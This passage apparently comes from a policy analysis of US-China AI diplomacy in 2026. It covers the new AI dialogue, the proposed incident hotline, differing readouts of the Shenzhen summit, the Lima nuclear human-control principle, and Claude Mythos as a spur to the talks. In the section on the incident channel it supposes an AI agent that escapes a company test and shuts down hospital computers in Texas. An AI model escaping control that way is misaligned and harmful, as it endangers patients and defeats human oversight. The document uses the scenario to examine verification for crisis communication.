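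China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry said it would handle the follow-up through the same mechanism. A Chinese broadcast report, reposted by the financial news site Wallstreetcn, said that He and Bessent led their respective sides in the AI discussion.

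In Geneva, the National Security Council and the State Department led the US delegation, and the Foreign Ministry led China's. The new leaders are much more senior and can take questions directly to their presidents. They also negotiate over tariffs, so they could exchange concessions in one field for something in another. But a trade dispute could now stop the AI talks too, and neither man's department is responsible for nuclear weapons.

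Both governments published the results at the end of the state visit. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost the same.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
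| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House's statement that the two countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text kept "artificial intelligence". In November, Xinhua's Chinese report used "super intelligence" when it paraphrased Trump and "artificial intelligence" when it paraphrased Xi. The two names don't imply that the governments disagree about the scope, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not a separate class of very advanced systems.

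According to Xinhua's Chinese readout, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi told Trump on 24 September that the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI, prevent its misuse together and keep it under human control. Trump replied that AI affected the future of humanity and that the countries should keep talking and cooperate more.

Lonergan thinks Xi's remark echoes the Lima statement. The idea is similar, but the remark is broader and vaguer. The Lima statement concerns one specific decision, whether to use nuclear weapons, whereas Xi was talking about AI as a whole and did not mention weapons. The Chinese readout also presents human control as Xi's own view, not as something the two presidents affirmed together.

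### How would the incident channel work?

Berkowitz said that some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, and that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

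These details matter because a warning is useful only if the other government believes it. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at a Chinese company and starts shutting down hospital computers in Texas. Chinese officials use the channel to say it was an accident. American officials have to decide within hours whether that is true, or whether the message is meant to delay their response to a deliberate attack.

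The experts who met in Thailand had faced the same difficulty and proposed preparing evidence in advance. In the hospital example, the evidence might include logs of the agent's actions and enough information about the model to help American engineers stop the agent. The Chinese company would probably consider much of this secret, and the Chinese government might worry that the Americans would use it to find weaknesses in other Chinese systems.

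A government also has to learn about an incident before it can report it. Private companies build the leading American models, so the US government could give a prompt warning only if those companies quickly told it what had gone wrong. Either government might prefer to stay silent if it thought the other would not discover the source of the incident.

It is also unclear whether the channel covers military systems. EconoTimes describes a channel for incidents involving a country's "models", the officials who set it up work on economic policy, and neither government has said that it would report a fault in its nuclear command. If an AI system in a nuclear warning centre mistook a satellite launch for an attack, that would ordinarily count as an AI incident, and a call to the other capital might prevent a disaster.

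Lonergan regards the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, not as arms control. Neither limits what the two countries can build, and the governments have announced no means of verification or enforcement. Such measures can still make a rival's behaviour easier to interpret. A government can also accept them without giving up a capability, which probably helps explain why the two sides agreed so quickly.

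### Did the November exchange take place?

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the coming summit in Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue. The two sides expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the exchange had yet to take place.

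Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met on 19 November, but by late November neither government was known to have announced a separate session of the dialogue. Officials may have held one privately, or the governments may have counted the summit as a session.

Xinhua's Chinese readout of the Shenzhen meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), lists He Lifeng and Wang Yi among those attending with Xi. Both had relevant experience. He Lifeng had led the AI talks in September, and Wang had dealt with Sullivan while the governments negotiated the Lima statement. The readout doesn't show that either of them spoke about AI.

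Three accounts of what the presidents agreed are public, and they differ in substance.

| Source | What it reports about AI |
|---|---|
| Xinhua, 19 November | Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control |
| Trump, 20 November | He and Xi agreed to make safety rules for AI together |
| Bessent, 20 November | The presidents agreed that humans must be involved in major military actions |

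The Chinese version is the most modest. Xinhua's English report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), attributes the passage on AI to Xi alone, though it records a joint decision to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. Neither the Chinese-language nor the English-language version mentions military AI or nuclear weapons.

Trump gave his account at a White House press conference, which the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026) reported in Chinese. The day before, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described the two presidents as taking opposite positions. Trump may see no contradiction, since he could oppose worldwide regulation and still accept a few rules made with China, though he did not list any such rules.

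Bessent gave the most specific account. According to AsiaOne, he told CNBC that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" and that this had nothing to do with competition between the two countries. He did not mention nuclear weapons, but a nuclear strike is a major military action, so the agreement he described would cover one.

If Bessent is right, the new understanding goes further than the Lima statement because it also covers conventional war. But its requirement is weaker, since the Lima statement requires human *control* of a decision and Bessent said only that a human must be *involved*. An officer who approves a list of 500 targets without reading it is involved in the attack, but it would be hard to claim that the officer controls it. "Major" is also undefined, and might mean the opening of a war or any strike that could kill a large number of people.

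China's silence does not disprove Bessent's account, because after Lima the main Chinese readout also omitted some points that the foreign ministry published elsewhere the same day. But both governments put the nuclear principle in writing in 2024, whereas the 2026 military understanding rests on one American official's television interview. A week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

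### What became of the nuclear principle?

The United States put a related principle into law soon after Lima. The National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024, states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The act also mentions the messages that confirm a launch order, so it covers some steps that the Lima statement leaves out. The presidents' meeting probably did not inspire the provision, because Congress had been working on the bill since the spring.

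The Trump administration has concentrated on using more AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes a June 2026 memorandum that directs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to ensure their systems are "robust, steerable, controllable". This policy is compatible with the Lima statement, which allows AI in every step leading up to a nuclear decision, and it makes those steps more important.

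The principle of human control has not produced much agreement in larger forums. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, with more than 110 countries in favour and the United States against. A government can believe in human control and still object to a text that countries without nuclear weapons helped write, especially if it fears that later texts will go further. But the vote showed that the Lima understanding had not made the United States willing to support a wider one.

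The international summits on military AI went in a similar direction. The United States endorsed the document from the Seoul summit in September 2024, and China did not. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, but this time the United States joined China in not endorsing it.

The principle has not spread to the other nuclear powers either. Britain and France already had a broader commitment, so Russia is the important one missing. CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit* (2026) reported that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin were expected to hold a rare joint meeting in China that November. The meeting would have been a good opportunity to invite Russia to endorse the principle, but there is no public sign that Trump or Xi planned to.

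### What revived the official talks?

MacCarthy and Schonander, who favour a technical exchange between the two countries, say the turning point came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, an AI model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The timing is consistent with their view, since the leaders had met in Busan without starting talks and agreed to start them at their first summit after the announcement.

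Bessent's interview with CNBC in May supports this explanation. He described Mythos as a sudden jump in the power of AI models, predicted similar jumps from OpenAI and Google, and then said the United States would discuss guardrails with China. He did not say outright that Mythos was the reason. Still, he made the connection at the time, and he became the American leader of the talks. No official has linked an unofficial dialogue to the Woodside, Geneva or Lima outcomes so directly.

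Before the summit, QOSHE's *Trump, Xi to huddle in China as AI race heats up* (2026), a copy of an article from The Hill, also described Mythos and similar models as forcing the White House to rethink an AI policy that had focused on innovation and staying ahead of China. A model that can find flaws in software anywhere threatens banks and power companies in both countries, which also explains Bessent's concern about who might get hold of such models.

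Mythos explains the change in Washington better than it explains Beijing's position. Xi had already raised AI in Busan, a little over five months before the announcement, so China probably needed less persuading. It may have wanted recognition as one of the two leading AI powers, or a place to complain about chip controls. It may also have shared the American fear of cyberattacks.

The summits also helped. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, with a fourth meeting planned for the G20 summit in Miami in December, and each meeting increased the demand for something to announce. A dialogue on AI still required little of either government, as it had in 2023. But a summit alone was not enough to produce one, as Busan had shown. By September there was also domestic pressure. ChinaTechNews reported weeks of growing calls from prominent people in technology and politics for stricter AI regulation.

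The Brookings and Tsinghua teams kept meeting while Trump's administration showed little interest in official talks. Their work may have kept some Chinese and American officials informed, but it was going on both before and after the change, so it can't easily explain why the change happened when it did.

The two teams also made proposals in September 2026. These cannot have inspired the government dialogue, which the presidents had agreed to four months earlier. The timing is closer for the incident channel, which US officials suggested to the Chinese team that same month. But even if the channel resembled the experts' ideas, that would be weak evidence of borrowing, because the Cold War hotline was a familiar model for letting rivals warn each other.

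### Why was there so little follow-through?

The change of administration explains the long gap between meetings fairly well. Trump's officials had not negotiated the Lima statement and had no personal reason to build on it, and they prioritized trade and chips for more than a year. But Biden's officials also held no second round in the eight months they had after Geneva. The change of president also did not end the talks, since Trump eventually agreed to a more permanent arrangement than Biden had achieved.

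Export controls are a less convincing explanation for the gap, because they stayed in place throughout. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the dispute over AI chips remained unresolved, but the presidents still met and discussed AI. The controls had dominated the Geneva talks, so they clearly can ruin a meeting, but they don't prevent one when both leaders want it.

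The dispute probably limits what the talks can achieve. The two sides plan to compare how they test advanced models, but a detailed account of a test can reveal what a model can do. American officials who restrict chips to slow Chinese AI will not want to share much that would help Chinese engineers improve it. Bessent said in November that American companies must keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

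Distrust has a similar effect. In his speech on 10 November, Bessent warned against illusions about the two countries' differences on AI. Trump's remark to Fox News in May was blunter, and in September he was still reluctant to add guardrails that might lose the United States its lead, according to ChinaTechNews. Under these conditions, both governments can accept a telephone line, but they would find it much harder to accept a limit that the other might secretly ignore.

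Nuclear secrecy, unlike these reasons, explains why the two countries have a dialogue on AI in general but not on AI in nuclear command. To develop the Lima statement, officials would have to discuss how each country detects an attack, how much its commanders rely on software and how an order reaches the forces. An enemy could use that information to plan a first strike. China has also long worried that such talks could lead to limits on its arsenal. Talks about hackers and commercial models don't carry these risks.

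The choice of negotiators has widened this separation. A Treasury secretary and a vice premier in charge of trade are unlikely to ask how a missile warning centre uses AI, and their staff would not be able to answer if they did. The governments would need to involve defence and nuclear officials or open another channel for them, and have announced neither.

Weak preparation for the Geneva talks probably did some damage, but less than its critics imply. A better meeting might have led to a second one in the summer of 2024, before the American election made it unattractive. It would not have overcome China's reluctance to discuss nuclear weapons or persuaded Trump to make AI safety a priority in 2025. The governments may be preparing poorly again. In mid-November 2026, with the next exchange due within two weeks, they still had not explained publicly what should trigger an alert.
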